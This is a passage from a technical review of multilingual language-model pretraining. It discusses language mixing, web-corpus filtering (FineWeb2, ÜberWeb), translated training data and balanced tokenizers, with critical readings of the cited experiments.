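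Foroutan and colleagues, by contrast, started from a model that already had 25 languages, so their results leave out the decline in performance from going from one language to 25. Under the natural distribution, adding more languages took little text away from those 25. When they used temperature sampling, which brings the languages closer to equal shares, the loss did rise.

The scaling law also implies that adding languages to a model raises loss only slightly if the amount of text in each language stays the same. In ATLAS, the term for model size grows with the number of languages to the power 0.11, so going from 25 to 400 languages raises it by 36%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, that adds roughly 0.03 to a loss of about 0.9, or 3%. This estimate is rough, because it uses coefficients from the English-only fit and Longpre and colleagues tested no more than 50 languages in this experiment.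 It is still the same order of magnitude as the 1% rise in English loss under temperature sampling.

The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Adding a language does little harm to the others if the developer can also add text for it. If the total is fixed, the new language's tokens replace tokens from other languages, and the sampling rule determines which languages lose them. Under Dag and colleagues' sampling rule, which has an exponent of 0.3, English fell from 19.4% of the tokens with 12 languages to 9.9% with 50 and 5.7% with 200. With a fixed token budget, this rule would make the model worse at English as languages were added, even if the model had unlimited capacity.

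### Equal shares of poor text

Giving a small language more training tokens helps only if it has enough good text. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the rising loss under temperature sampling partly to noisy text from the smallest languages, which this method samples more often.

Such text can be very poor. In mC4, the web corpus that Chung and colleagues started from, only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages and 10% were not language. If language C in the earlier example had a corpus like this, UniMax's 10 billion tokens for it would include only about 4 billion tokens of C, assuming documents of similar length. Because sampling rules use only the labels, increasing a language's share also increases the amount of mislabelled and non-language text.

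Stricter filtering removes much of the noise but also leaves less text to repeat. When Chung and colleagues raised the minimum confidence for language identification from 70% to 95%, they lost 86% of the Welsh documents. If Welsh tokens fell by the same proportion, a temperature of 3.3 would reduce the Welsh share by only about 45%, so the model would go through the remaining Welsh text about four times as often as before. A cap on repetition is therefore more important after stricter filtering.

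Foroutan and colleagues also tried to measure how small languages affect a large one. They removed English from the training data and varied the share of 1,789 small languages from 6% to 33%, with 45 larger languages making up the rest. They report that English loss rose as the small languages' share grew, and they attribute this to having less text in languages related to English. The figure caption states the opposite, so the result is weak evidence in either direction. The design also can't separate the effect of noise from that of having less German and French text, because increasing the share of small languages always reduced the share of large ones.

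In most of these experiments, raising a small language's share adds noisy text, repeats the limited good text and takes tokens from larger languages at the same time. Separating these effects requires experiments that change the text while keeping the shares fixed.

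## Controlled experiments on data quality, filtering and translated text

A developer can improve the training text in a language without changing that language's share of the tokens, either by filtering out bad documents or by adding new ones, usually translated from English. Researchers have tested both approaches in ablations, mostly in languages with plenty of text, because a strict filter has to leave enough to train on.

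### Identifying the language

FineWeb2, the public corpus of non-English web text, has the best-documented filtering pipeline. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*FineWeb2*, 2025) built the corpus from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They extracted the text of each page, blocked adult sites and set aside the roughly 40% of documents in English. To test each later step, they trained models of 1.46 billion parameters on text processed with and without that step. Each model learned only one language, so interference between languages could not affect the results. The nine test languages were Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish.

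The pipeline begins with language identification, in which a small program gives each document a language label and a confidence score. The team chose GlotLID, which recognises 1,880 languages and has separate labels for different scripts and for garbled text. An older program that recognises 176 languages led to slightly better models in the lower-resource test languages. But when a program has no label for a language, documents in that language are lost or labelled as a related language.

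Labelling errors do far more damage in small languages. Precision is the share of documents with a given label that really are in that language:

precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

Here x is the language's share of the crawl, r is the share of its documents that the program labels correctly, and f is the share of all other documents that it wrongly labels as that language. Suppose r is 95% and f is 0.1% for both Czech, which makes up 1.15% of the crawl, and Kinyarwanda, which makes up 0.003%. Precision is then 92% for Czech and under 3% for Kinyarwanda. Although the program's error rates are the same for both languages, nearly everything in its Kinyarwanda corpus is in some other language.

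Penedo and colleagues' pipeline initially labelled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers and little presence online. That was more than the 1.32 terabytes of Spanish in the finished corpus, and most of the text labelled Dagbani was English and German.

Earlier corpora such as mC4 used one confidence threshold for every language. FineWeb2's threshold depends on how the scores are distributed in each language:

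threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

The team checked this formula by training models at many thresholds. The scores below are averages over several tests, rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means every answer is right:

| Language | Formula's threshold | Best range in tests | Score, no threshold | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.80 and above | 12.0 | 12.7 |
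| Arabic | 0.88 | 0.88 to 0.90 | 14.9 | 16.1 |
| Chinese | 0.74 | 0.90 to 0.94 | 14.4 | 15.1 |
| Hindi | 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.56 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Swahili | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.54 | 8.8 | 11.6 |

Swahili gained the most, with the score rising from 8.8 to 10.9 when the formula's threshold removed 64% of the documents labelled Swahili. In Hindi, the formula's threshold fell outside the best range, and models trained with thresholds close to it scored 9.3 and 9.5, slightly below the model with no threshold. Most of the differences between neighbouring thresholds are small enough to be noise, but the Swahili gain probably isn't noise.

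### Duplicates, rules and word lists

The next step removes near-copies. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, which quickly estimates how much the five-word sequences in two documents overlap. With their settings, the program matches two documents with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, where s is the overlap. That is 92% when s is 0.8 and 5% when s is 0.5. The method requires splitting text into words, which is difficult in languages such as Thai and Chinese that don't put spaces between them. When a language had no word-splitting program, the team used one made for a closely related language. That program may split words in the wrong places, which would also distort the rules that come next.

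These rules remove documents that look like junk, such as those that repeat lines, contain too many symbols or lack common words like "the". Rules written for English don't carry over to other languages, since Chinese words have fewer characters on average and German words have more. For two of the three groups of rules, the English limits were unusable because they would have removed either more than three-quarters of the text in at least one language or nothing.

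The team trained 207 models to compare ways of adapting the limits. For two groups of rules, the best methods used each language's Wikipedia as a sample of normal text. One set each limit to exclude the most extreme 10% of the Wikipedia text. The chosen settings removed between 26% and 47% of the crawled text on average, depending on the group.

Wikipedia can be a poor sample of a small language because editors often copy in English articles to translate later. The list of common Dagbani words taken from Wikipedia therefore contained many English ones, and English documents passed the rule meant to catch them. After Penedo and colleagues cleaned the Wikipedias and rebuilt the lists, the rule removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani text.

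About a third of 1,900 languages still looked contaminated, so the team added a final filter for them. It keeps a document only if it contains a word that is common in that language and rare elsewhere, or if its web address points to the language. Native speakers then checked 2,000 documents in each of three languages:

| Language | Correct before the filter | Correct after the filter |
|---|---|---|
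| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% |
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% |

The filter worked well for Bavarian, but nearly three-quarters of the Gilaki documents it kept were in other languages. FineWeb2 lists 2.4 million documents as Moroccan Arabic. If the check was representative, only about 100,000 of them are in Moroccan Arabic, and many of the rest are presumably in other kinds of Arabic.

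Correctly labelled text can also be very narrow. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and 1,226 of them have more than 100 documents. In 70% of the combinations, over half of the documents come from Wikipedia or Bible-related sites, mostly the latter.

### How much each step helped

After filtering, Penedo and colleagues added back some of the copies they had removed. Pages that had appeared on the web a moderate number of times passed the rules more often than pages that had appeared once or thousands of times. The team took this as a sign of quality and repeated such pages up to ten times, a step it calls rehydration. Models trained on 350 billion tokens scored as follows:

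| Language | Language identification only | Plus deduplication | Plus rules | Plus rehydration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

The rules added about 2.0 points on average, rehydration 1.4 and deduplication 0.5. Overall, scores rose in all six languages, by 2.0 to 5.3 points.

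Hindi, Telugu and Swahili are missing from these results, probably because they have too little text. The finished Swahili corpus has 570 million words, or about a billion tokens, so a run of 350 billion tokens would go through it more than 300 times. The evidence for each step therefore comes from medium- and high-resource languages, although the steps fail most often in low-resource ones.

Penedo and colleagues also compared FineWeb2 with earlier multilingual corpora, and it produced better models in 11 of 14 languages. One exception was Indonesian, where a model trained on the second release of the European HPLT corpus scored 22.4, against 20.3 for one trained on FineWeb2. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) have since released a successor, *HPLT 3.0*, which includes monolingual text, translated pairs, tests and pretrained models. FineWeb2's automatic pipeline can cover a thousand languages,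 but in some of them, corpora that specialists had tuned by hand also produced better models.

### Scoring documents for quality

Rule-based filters remove junk, but they can't distinguish a clear explanation from a dull one. Many developers train a small model to score each document and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Training the model requires examples of good text, which hardly exist outside the largest languages, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse English examples.

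Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, trained a classifier to separate good English text from ordinary English web pages, then applied it unchanged to French. The classifier's input came from a multilingual model that converts each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar numbers whatever their language.

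Keeping only the 10% of French documents with the highest quality scores improved models with 1.3 billion parameters trained only on French. The average score on common-sense and science tests rose from 51.6% to 54.2% with FineWeb2, and from 48.4% to 50.4% with RedPajama2, a less carefully cleaned corpus. Models trained on unfiltered FineWeb2 scored higher than those trained on filtered RedPajama2, so filtering by quality score did not make up for weaker cleaning beforehand.

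The method has two limits for small languages. Its multilingual model supports about 50 languages, including Burmese and Gujarati but not Swahili, Yoruba, Bengali or Tamil. It also needs a huge amount of text. Seto and colleagues wanted at least 200 billion tokens left after discarding 90%, so they needed at least 2 trillion to start with, and they found only French, German and Chinese suitable. When they kept 5% of RedPajama2, they had to repeat the text and the gains levelled off. Keeping a tenth of FineWeb2's Swahili would leave about 100 million tokens.

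In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained classifiers to select text in languages other than English. Seto and colleagues report that the examples of good text used to train these classifiers included translated MMLU questions and questions from INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge. Selecting text that resembles exam questions will probably improve a model's exam results. It is harder to judge whether this helps as much with other tasks, because researchers also use these question sets to measure the improvement.

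*MuRating* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined several existing English quality scorers by having them compare documents in pairs. It then translated documents, carried the English judgements over to the translations, and trained one scorer for 17 languages. Models with 1.2 and 7 billion parameters trained on its selections had higher average accuracy, in English and in other languages, than models trained on text from four rival methods. The approach assumes that a document is as good in translation as in the original. It could also teach the scorer to prefer text that reads like translated English, which average accuracy on translated tests would not reveal.

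*Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) presents JQL, a method that uses language models to judge whether a document has educational value. In tests across 35 languages, it clearly outperformed rule-based filtering, and it reportedly also works in languages it was not built for. That would make it the most promising of these methods for small languages. But model judges are often unreliable in such languages, so native speakers would need to check a sample of the selected documents, as they did for FineWeb2's three contaminated languages.

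### Separating quality from language

A bilingual model can do worse than a monolingual one because the second language interferes, or because the text in that language is worse. Seto and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two causes. They first trained models on mC4 without controlling for quality. The English-only model scored 56.3% on the English tests, and a model trained on half English and half French scored 53.5%. In French, the bilingual model scored 49.6%, slightly above the French-only model's 49.0%.

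They then translated English documents into French, so both languages had the same content. They used mC4 as the low-quality source and FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, as the high-quality one. This let them vary language and quality separately.

After 200 billion tokens, the bilingual model trained on high-quality text scored within about one point of the English-only model in English. Mixing high- and low-quality English text lowered the score by a similarly small amount. Models trained on two languages and text of mixed quality scored about two points lower in English on average. Models trained only on low-quality text did much worse than any of these, whichever languages they were trained on.

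After only 30 billion tokens, however, the bilingual model was 2 to 2.5 points behind the English-only model, even with high-quality text in both languages. It had seen half as much English, and a model this size still benefits from more text at that stage. Part of the penalty for adding a language therefore comes from poor text, and part comes from having less text in the first language, which matters less as training gets longer. The main experiment involved only two closely related languages, so it can't show what happens with fifty.

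### ÜberWeb's three mixtures

In *ÜberWeb*, the team at DatologyAI goes further and argues that the curse of multilinguality comes from correctable flaws in the data. It trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. For every pair of languages it compared three mixtures:

| English half | Other half | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of DCLM, a public English corpus | Random sample of FineWeb2 | Baseline |
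| Curated by DatologyAI | Random sample of FineWeb2 | Other language gained 3.9% on average |
| Curated by DatologyAI | Curated by DatologyAI | Other language gained up to 16.9% |

The gains are relative, so an average gain of 3.9% would turn a score of 40% into 41.6%. Scores are averages over translated MMLU, translated school science questions and the reading test Belebele. Curating only the English half helped 12 of the 13 languages, with Bengali the exception. When the non-English half was curated too, the English score also rose, by 1.2% on average.

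The DatologyAI team describes its largest figure, 16.9%, as a maximum in the abstract and conclusion, but elsewhere compares it directly with the 3.9% average, as if it were also an average. It is more likely a maximum, in which case the average gain from curating both halves is smaller. The team published this experiment's per-language scores only as a bar chart, so readers can estimate that average but not calculate it exactly.

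Spanish, French and German gained 8.6% from better English text, while Hindi and Arabic gained 3.9%. The DatologyAI team attributes this difference to similarity with English, and found a correlation of −0.62 between a language's distance from English and its gain. Similarity can't be the whole explanation. If the overall average was also 3.9%, the other eight languages gained only about 2% on average, and they include Portuguese, which is much closer to English than Hindi or Arabic are.

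### A trillion tokens with little text outside English

The team then trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of mixed text. The non-English share was 5% for the first 650 billion tokens, 10% for the next 250 billion and 20% for the last 100 billion. That comes to 77.5 billion non-English tokens, or 7.75% of the total, and about 6 billion for each of the 13 languages. The team estimates that Llama 3.2 used about 100 billion tokens for each language it supports.

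The table shows averages over the same three tests, on which guessing gets about 25%. Compute is relative to DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model:

| Model | Compute | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 8B | 1 | 68% | 63% | 49% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 65% | 54% | 47% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18 | 79% | 72% | 63% | 61% |
| Sarvam-1 2B | 1 | n/a | n/a | 53% | 51% |

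DatologyAI's model beat Llama 3.1 8B with a fifteenth of the compute. This supports the earlier evidence that a low non-English share need not do much harm. But there was no comparison run on a trillion uncurated tokens, and the models in the table differ in many ways besides curation. The team drew its trillion tokens at random from a 20-trillion-token corpus that includes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, so the advantage could come from rewriting documents as much as from selecting them.

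The languages with the least text gained least. In Hindi and Bengali, Sarvam-1, which an Indian company built for Indian languages, beat DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model on all three tests with a quarter of the parameters and the same compute. Sarvam-1 had about 200 billion tokens of Hindi and 100 billion of Bengali, and DatologyAI's 6 billion curated tokens did not make up for that much ordinary text. The DatologyAI team writes that its models can match or exceed specialised models such as Sarvam-1, and in Korean its 8-billion-parameter model did beat a specialised rival overall.

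Curation did not narrow the gap between languages. DatologyAI's model scored 23 points lower in Bengali than in Spanish, compared with a gap of about 22 points for Llama and 18 for Qwen. The curated model looks very efficient when judged by its average score, but its lowest score is only a point above Llama's.

### Is the curse mostly bad data?

To show that poor data causes the curse of multilinguality, an experiment would have to vary both the number of languages and the quality of the text. If poor data is the cause, the penalty for adding languages should shrink as the text improves. DatologyAI trained all its controlled models on two languages, with no monolingual models for comparison. Its experiment shows that curation raises scores, but scores could rise even if the penalty stayed the same size. The gains from curating English may simply be transfer to the other language, since two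 of the three tests are translations of English questions, and a model trained on better English text has more of the relevant knowledge.

The baseline makes the result harder to interpret. The DatologyAI team points out that DCLM and FineWeb2 are both heavily filtered, and it calls them "uncurated" only because its own pipeline had not processed them. Most of the obvious junk was therefore already gone. The gains could come from stricter selection or from having a model rewrite documents in clearer prose, and only stricter selection would fit an explanation based on noisy text. DatologyAI has described these components in general terms but has not published the pipeline, so outsiders can't test them separately.

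DatologyAI also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells data curation. The web version of *ÜberWeb* ends by inviting readers to book a call. An independent replication would therefore be useful, but the published details are too few to allow one.

The choice of languages is a more serious limitation. The team describes Hindi, Bengali and Arabic as comparatively low-resource, but Arabic has more text in FineWeb2 than Korean or Vietnamese. Hindi and Bengali are the smallest, with 25 and 39 billion tokens. FineWeb2 has about 20 times as many words of Hindi as of Swahili, and most African languages have far less text than Swahili. A developer who discards most of 25 billion tokens still has text left to train on, but Swahili has too little for such heavy filtering.

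Foroutan and colleagues also suspected noisy text, writing that the problem "resembles a curse of data quality". Seto and colleagues' experiment comes closest to separating the effect of noise from that of a shortage of text, and its results suggest that both contribute. Better text probably removes a good part of the penalty in languages with plenty of text, but nobody has yet tested this in languages with little.

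### Adding text by translation

Filtering reduces the text available in a language, while translation adds to it. A developer who has used all the available Maltese text can train on it again, with quickly diminishing returns, or add new text by translating English documents.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, built TransWebEdu, a corpus covering 10 languages. They split each document in a high-quality English corpus into sentences, translated the sentences one at a time with a translation model, and rejoined them into documents. This method is simple, but the model translates each sentence without the surrounding text, so it may mistake what a pronoun refers to or translate the same term inconsistently.

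*Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a model called CuatroLLM. It matched or beat Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 on five reasoning tasks in languages other than English, using about 6% as many training tokens as Llama 3.2.

The choice of which English documents to translate matters a great deal. DatologyAI's team tested this with 3-billion-parameter models in Hindi, Bengali and Arabic, keeping the curated English half of the training data the same in every run. Adding translations of randomly chosen English documents to the FineWeb2 text gave only marginal gains, while adding translations of documents that a quality classifier had scored highly gave an average relative gain of 5.1%. The team had earlier found that using models to rewrite documents also worked much better when the originals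 were good. Its full curation pipeline beat both kinds of translation by a wide margin in the three languages.

FineTranslations, a dataset that Hugging Face researchers released in 2026, instead contains text from many languages translated into English. According to the DatologyAI team, its main purpose was to make models better at translating. Such a dataset could also add local knowledge to the English text that most models learn from, although that wasn't its makers' goal.

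### What translated text carries over

Translated text keeps the content of its source, so an English article about American high schools is still about American high schools when translated into Norwegian. Translated text also has a slightly unnatural style, known as "translationese".

Seto and colleagues' French results show what this can cost. They trained bilingual models of the same size with the same English text, and changed only the French half:

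| French text | Common sense and science | MMLU | French multiple choice | Regional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2 | 53.7% | 29.6% | 60.2% | 31.5% |
| Translated FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% | 31.1% | 54.5% | 29.6% |
| Best 10% of FineWeb2 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 61.7% | 32.8% |

Training on translated text gave the best MMLU score, but the results were about 6 points worse than with unfiltered FineWeb2 on the French multiple-choice tests and 2 points worse on regional knowledge. MMLU and the common-sense and science tests are themselves translated from English, which gives a model trained on translated English an advantage. A developer who checked only those two columns would conclude that translated text was better than ordinary French web pages. Selecting good French documents gave the best score in the other three columns.

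The same team found a similar limit in Chinese, using exam questions written for Chinese students as the test. Translated English educational pages did worse than educational pages written in Chinese, which Seto and colleagues attribute to topics that the English pages hardly cover. Both sources had been through the same kind of selection, so that is unlikely to explain the gap.

Idahl and colleagues, who built the translated corpus that OpenEuroLLM used for Prelude, compared models trained on their Norwegian translations with models trained on text written in Norwegian. The models trained on native text did better on idioms and local knowledge in both of Norwegian's written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. The models trained on translated text sometimes did better on Norwegian versions of English tests. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of text complement each other. For some languages,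 the corpus also includes translations of the same documents by several systems, so others can measure how much the choice of translation system matters.

Translated text therefore helps most when a language has too little text of its own, the source documents are good, and the missing knowledge is general, such as science. It can't supply local knowledge or natural style, so a developer would still want to include all the good native text available. The experiments so far had reliable translation systems, and none tested a language with as little web text as Kinyarwanda. Burkert and colleagues found that translation is worse in such languages, so a model trained on machine-translated Kinyarwanda might learn the translation system's mistakes along with the content.

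## Tokenizers trained on balanced data

Developers can build a tokenizer's vocabulary from a more even sample of languages. This makes the model cheaper to use in languages that would otherwise need many more tokens than English, but it is less clear that it makes the model better.

### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

Most open-weight models use a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, while a Khmer or Telugu letter takes three. A program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. If "t" and "h" are the most frequent pair, "th" becomes a token, and a later merge may join it to "e" to make "the". To split new text, the program applies the merges in the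 order it learned them.

Each merge joins the pair with the highest count in the whole sample. If the sample is 90% English and 1% Khmer, a Khmer pair must be 90 times as common in Khmer text as an English pair is in English text to get the same count. Nearly all the early merges are therefore English, and the vocabulary may be full before many Khmer words have become tokens. Khmer is also at a disadvantage because a single letter needs two merges to become one token.

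Most tokenizers split text by fixed rules before any merging, and many of these rules were written for English. *MoTo* (Altıntaş and Raffel, 2026) gives the example of a rule that separates English endings such as "'d". It cuts the Turkish "Türkiye'de" ("in Turkey") into "Türkiye", "'d" and "e". Merges can't cross these splits, so balancing the sample doesn't remove them.

### What extra tokens cost

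Take a sentence that needs 20 tokens in English and 60 in another script. Bergmanis and colleagues, who built TildeOpen, list three consequences: using the model costs more, less text fits into its input, and training takes more computation for the same content. The figures below assume a price of one dollar per million tokens and an input limit of 8,192 tokens, which is Tiny Aya's:

| | English | Other script |
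|---|---|---|
| Tokens per sentence | 20 | 60 |
| Price of processing a million sentences | $20 | $60 |
| Sentences that fit in the input | 409 | 136 |
| Sentences in a billion training tokens | 50 million | 17 million |

The last row matters for language balance because a developer who gives both languages the same number of training tokens gives the second one only a third as much content.

Real gaps can be larger. In *To Each Language Its Tokenizer*, Signe, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) timed models of several sizes on the same sentences with different tokenizers. A 30-billion-parameter model took 6.6 times as long to process Telugu with Qwen3's tokenizer as with one made only for Telugu. In English, it ran as fast with Qwen3's tokenizer as with an English-only one.

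### Two ways to balance the sample

Salamanca and colleagues set each language's share of Tiny Aya's tokenizer sample with this formula:

w_i = (d_i · b_i) / Σ (d_n · b_n)

Here d_i is a weight for the amount of text in language i, and b_i is a weight for the group of languages that share its family and script. Suppose Russian, Hindi and Khmer supply 80%, 15% and 5% of the text, and their groups have invented weights of 1, 4 and 12. The products are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, so Russian gets 40% of the sample and the other two get 30% each. The scheme comes from earlier work by Diana Abagyan and colleagues. The Cohere team drew 50 gigabytes of FineWeb-2 text with this scheme and built a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens.

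A vocabulary that size takes up a large share of a small model's parameters. The model learns an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for every token, and these embeddings account for about 0.5 billion of Tiny Aya's 3.35 billion parameters.

Bergmanis and colleagues trained a tokenizer, counted the tokens it needed for Flores sentences, which have the same meaning in every language, and adjusted each language's share of the tokenizer's training sample. They repeated this until equivalent sentences took similar numbers of tokens across languages. English ended up with 200 million bytes, less than 5% of the sample, although it later supplied about 20% of the model's training tokens.

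The adjustment covered only 17 "focus" languages of TildeOpen's 34, including Latvian, Estonian and Ukrainian but also German and Russian. Irish, Maltese and Icelandic were outside this group and received 20 million bytes each, which the team describes as baseline support. The adjustment therefore did not guarantee equal treatment for the languages with the least text.

### Counting the tokens

Salamanca and colleagues compared Tiny Aya's tokenizer with those of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and SmolLM3. Tiny Aya's tokenizer used the fewest or nearly the fewest tokens per character in most scripts. SmolLM3's used the most, especially in Burmese and in Ge'ez, the script used for Amharic.

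Signe and colleagues made an independent count on Flores sentences, without SmolLM3. The last column is a byte-pair tokenizer trained on that language alone, with only 24,000 tokens:

| Tokens per character | Tiny Aya | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Single-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Nepali | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Swahili | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
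| Somali | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.37 | 1.46 | 0.23 |
| Sinhala | 2.44 | 0.48 | 1.45 | 0.27 |

Tiny Aya's tokenizer treats languages far more evenly than Qwen3's, but only slightly more evenly than Gemma 3's. Across the 20 languages in the count other than Sinhala, Tiny Aya averages 0.28 tokens per character, compared with 0.30 for Gemma 3 and 0.45 for Qwen3. The Cohere team singled out Telugu as a strength, and in this count Tiny Aya uses fewer tokens for Telugu than Qwen3 does, but not fewer than Gemma 3.

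The Sinhala figure means that Tiny Aya's tokenizer breaks the script almost into single bytes. Signe and colleagues present Sinhala as a supported language, but neither it nor Somali is on Tiny Aya's own list of 70 languages. Balancing the training sample helps the languages the developer has chosen, but it can leave the rest worse off than they would be under a tokenizer with no special weighting.

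Even the balanced tokenizers need far more tokens than the single-language ones in most of these languages, partly because so many languages share the vocabulary. When Signe and colleagues trained one tokenizer with a 256,000-token vocabulary on 21 European languages, it came within 4% of the single-language tokenizers.

### Changing the merge rule

Developers can also keep the sample unchanged and change how the program chooses merges. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small set of sentences translated into every language. Before each merge, the program finds the language whose translations take the most tokens. It then joins the most frequent pair in that language's text, rather than the most frequent pair overall.

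They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens and approaches 1 as the gap widens. For a 128,000-token vocabulary covering 30 languages, the new rule cut the coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007. The average sentence took about 36 tokens under either rule, so the gain for the worst-served languages barely changed overall token use.

The team then trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the tokenizer. They used a milder version of the method that makes the first half of the merges in the usual way. Compared with the standard tokenizer, average scores rose in 14 of 22 languages, fell in six and stayed the same in two. The mean gain was 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

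This test could easily have missed a real effect. Many scores were close to the level of guessing, including Bengali at 25.0%, where guessing would get 25%. The standard tokenizer was also already fairly balanced across languages, because the researchers had flattened its training sample with a temperature of 3.3.

### Better models or cheaper ones

Altıntaş and Raffel found clearer gains. They also changed only the tokenizer, training models with about a billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on 100 billion tokens. Of these, 40 billion were English and the rest were in 20 other languages. Each language has its own tokenizer with 8,000 tokens, and the model's vocabulary is the union of all 21, about 120,000 tokens. Scores improved in 18 of the 21 languages compared with a model that used Llama 3's tokenizer. Farsi, Chinese, Japanese, Turkish and Vietnamese gained most, while Italian,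 German, Spanish and French gained little. English scores stayed about the same, even though English had only 8,000 tokens of its own.

Ordinary multilingual tokenizers trained on the same mixture of languages as the model also beat Llama 3's in most languages. Some of the benefit therefore comes from matching the tokenizer's training data to the model's. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller gains may be noise.

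The largest study of this kind, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026), complicates the case for balance. The researchers trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers and measured loss in bits per byte of the original text rather than per token. The main models had 1.27 billion parameters and trained on 9.2 billion tokens in 31 languages, along with code and mathematics.

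Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's sample raised the loss on that language in all 31 cases, most of all for Chinese (by 0.264) and Korean (by 0.088). Expanding the sample from the six largest languages to all 31 lowered the loss on 30 of them, and the loss on English changed by less than the noise between runs.

Giving small languages more than their proportional share did not help them. When five tokenizers were retrained with equal weights for the 30 languages other than English, average loss in the 15 smallest languages rose all five times. Another test inverted the sample, giving the largest shares to the languages with the least training text. Tamil received the largest share, and its loss rose by 0.267, more than that of any other language.

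Meister and colleagues suspect that the models had too little text to learn the embeddings of the added tokens. A new Tamil token is useful only if it appears often enough in training. Tamil's loss rose only about half as much when they used a corpus large enough that no document was repeated, which supports this explanation.

The amount of training text may also explain why the two studies disagree about giving each language the same number of tokens in the vocabulary. Altıntaş and Raffel saw gains from doing so, but their models had about 3 billion training tokens per non-English language, while the larger study's models had roughly 0.1 billion. Tiny Aya trained on about 650 times as many tokens as the larger study's models, so its extra vocabulary tokens for small languages may have done no harm. Only an ablation at that scale could show whether they helped.

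Meister and colleagues recommend starting from proportional weights and testing any change language by language. They also found a way to compare candidate tokenizers with little compute. A statistical model that used nine measurements of each tokenizer in each language correctly predicted 89% of the time which of two tokenizers would give the lower average loss. It was right 74% of the time when each measurement was a single value for all languages together.

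Much of the benefit of a more efficient tokenizer may come from training the model on more text. Developers usually fix the number of training tokens, so if each token holds more Farsi, the model trains on more Farsi for the same computation. Altıntaş and Raffel suggest that this contributed to their results. When Meister and colleagues adjusted for the amount of text each model was trained on, the link between efficiency and lower loss was significant under only one of their four methods.

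If that is right, a better tokenizer mostly saves computation, and a developer could get a similar model by training on more tokens. The saving matters most in languages with more text than the developer has the compute to use. A language like Swahili has so little text that a developer can train on all of it well within budget, so a better tokenizer adds no new training data. Swahili users would still pay less per sentence and fit longer documents into the input.

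### The cost of sharing a vocabulary

A multilingual vocabulary can make a model worse at English, because other languages take up room that English words would have filled. In the ATLAS experiments, Longpre and colleagues trained models on one language at a time, some with a vocabulary made for that language and others with a multilingual one. Those with the multilingual vocabulary needed more computation to reach the same loss. Training on many languages as well as sharing a vocabulary also hurt performance, most of all in English.

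The researchers explain the English result by transfer, since English gains less from other languages than they gain from it. Transfer can't explain the harm from the vocabulary alone, because those models were trained on a single language. That harm more likely arose because their vocabulary had only 64,000 tokens. In the study by Meister and colleagues, which used about 128,000 tokens, covering more languages did not measurably hurt English.

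Enlarging the vocabulary slows models down, especially small ones. Signe and colleagues found that a model with 0.5 billion parameters took 58% longer to process English with a vocabulary of about 387,000 tokens than with one of 24,000. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the difference was 7%. They propose loading only the parts of the vocabulary that a user's languages need. Models trained to work this way scored about as well as one that always used a full shared vocabulary.

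### Learning languages later

A tokenizer may matter more when developers add languages after pretraining. *One Tokenizer to Rule Them All* (Abagyan et al., 2025) found that a single tokenizer trained on many languages gives a model more "plasticity", the ability to adapt to languages in later training. Tests run straight after pretraining, like most of those above, would miss this benefit.

Changing the tokenizer of a finished model seems to achieve less. *LangMAP* (2026) compares several ways of doing this, combined with further training in languages such as Finnish, Turkish and Hungarian. The further training improved results more than any choice of tokenizer did. Adding new tokens lowered the loss in every target language but made results in English modestly worse. Keeping the old vocabulary and changing only how text was split into tokens increased the loss.

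## Continued pretraining of an existing open model

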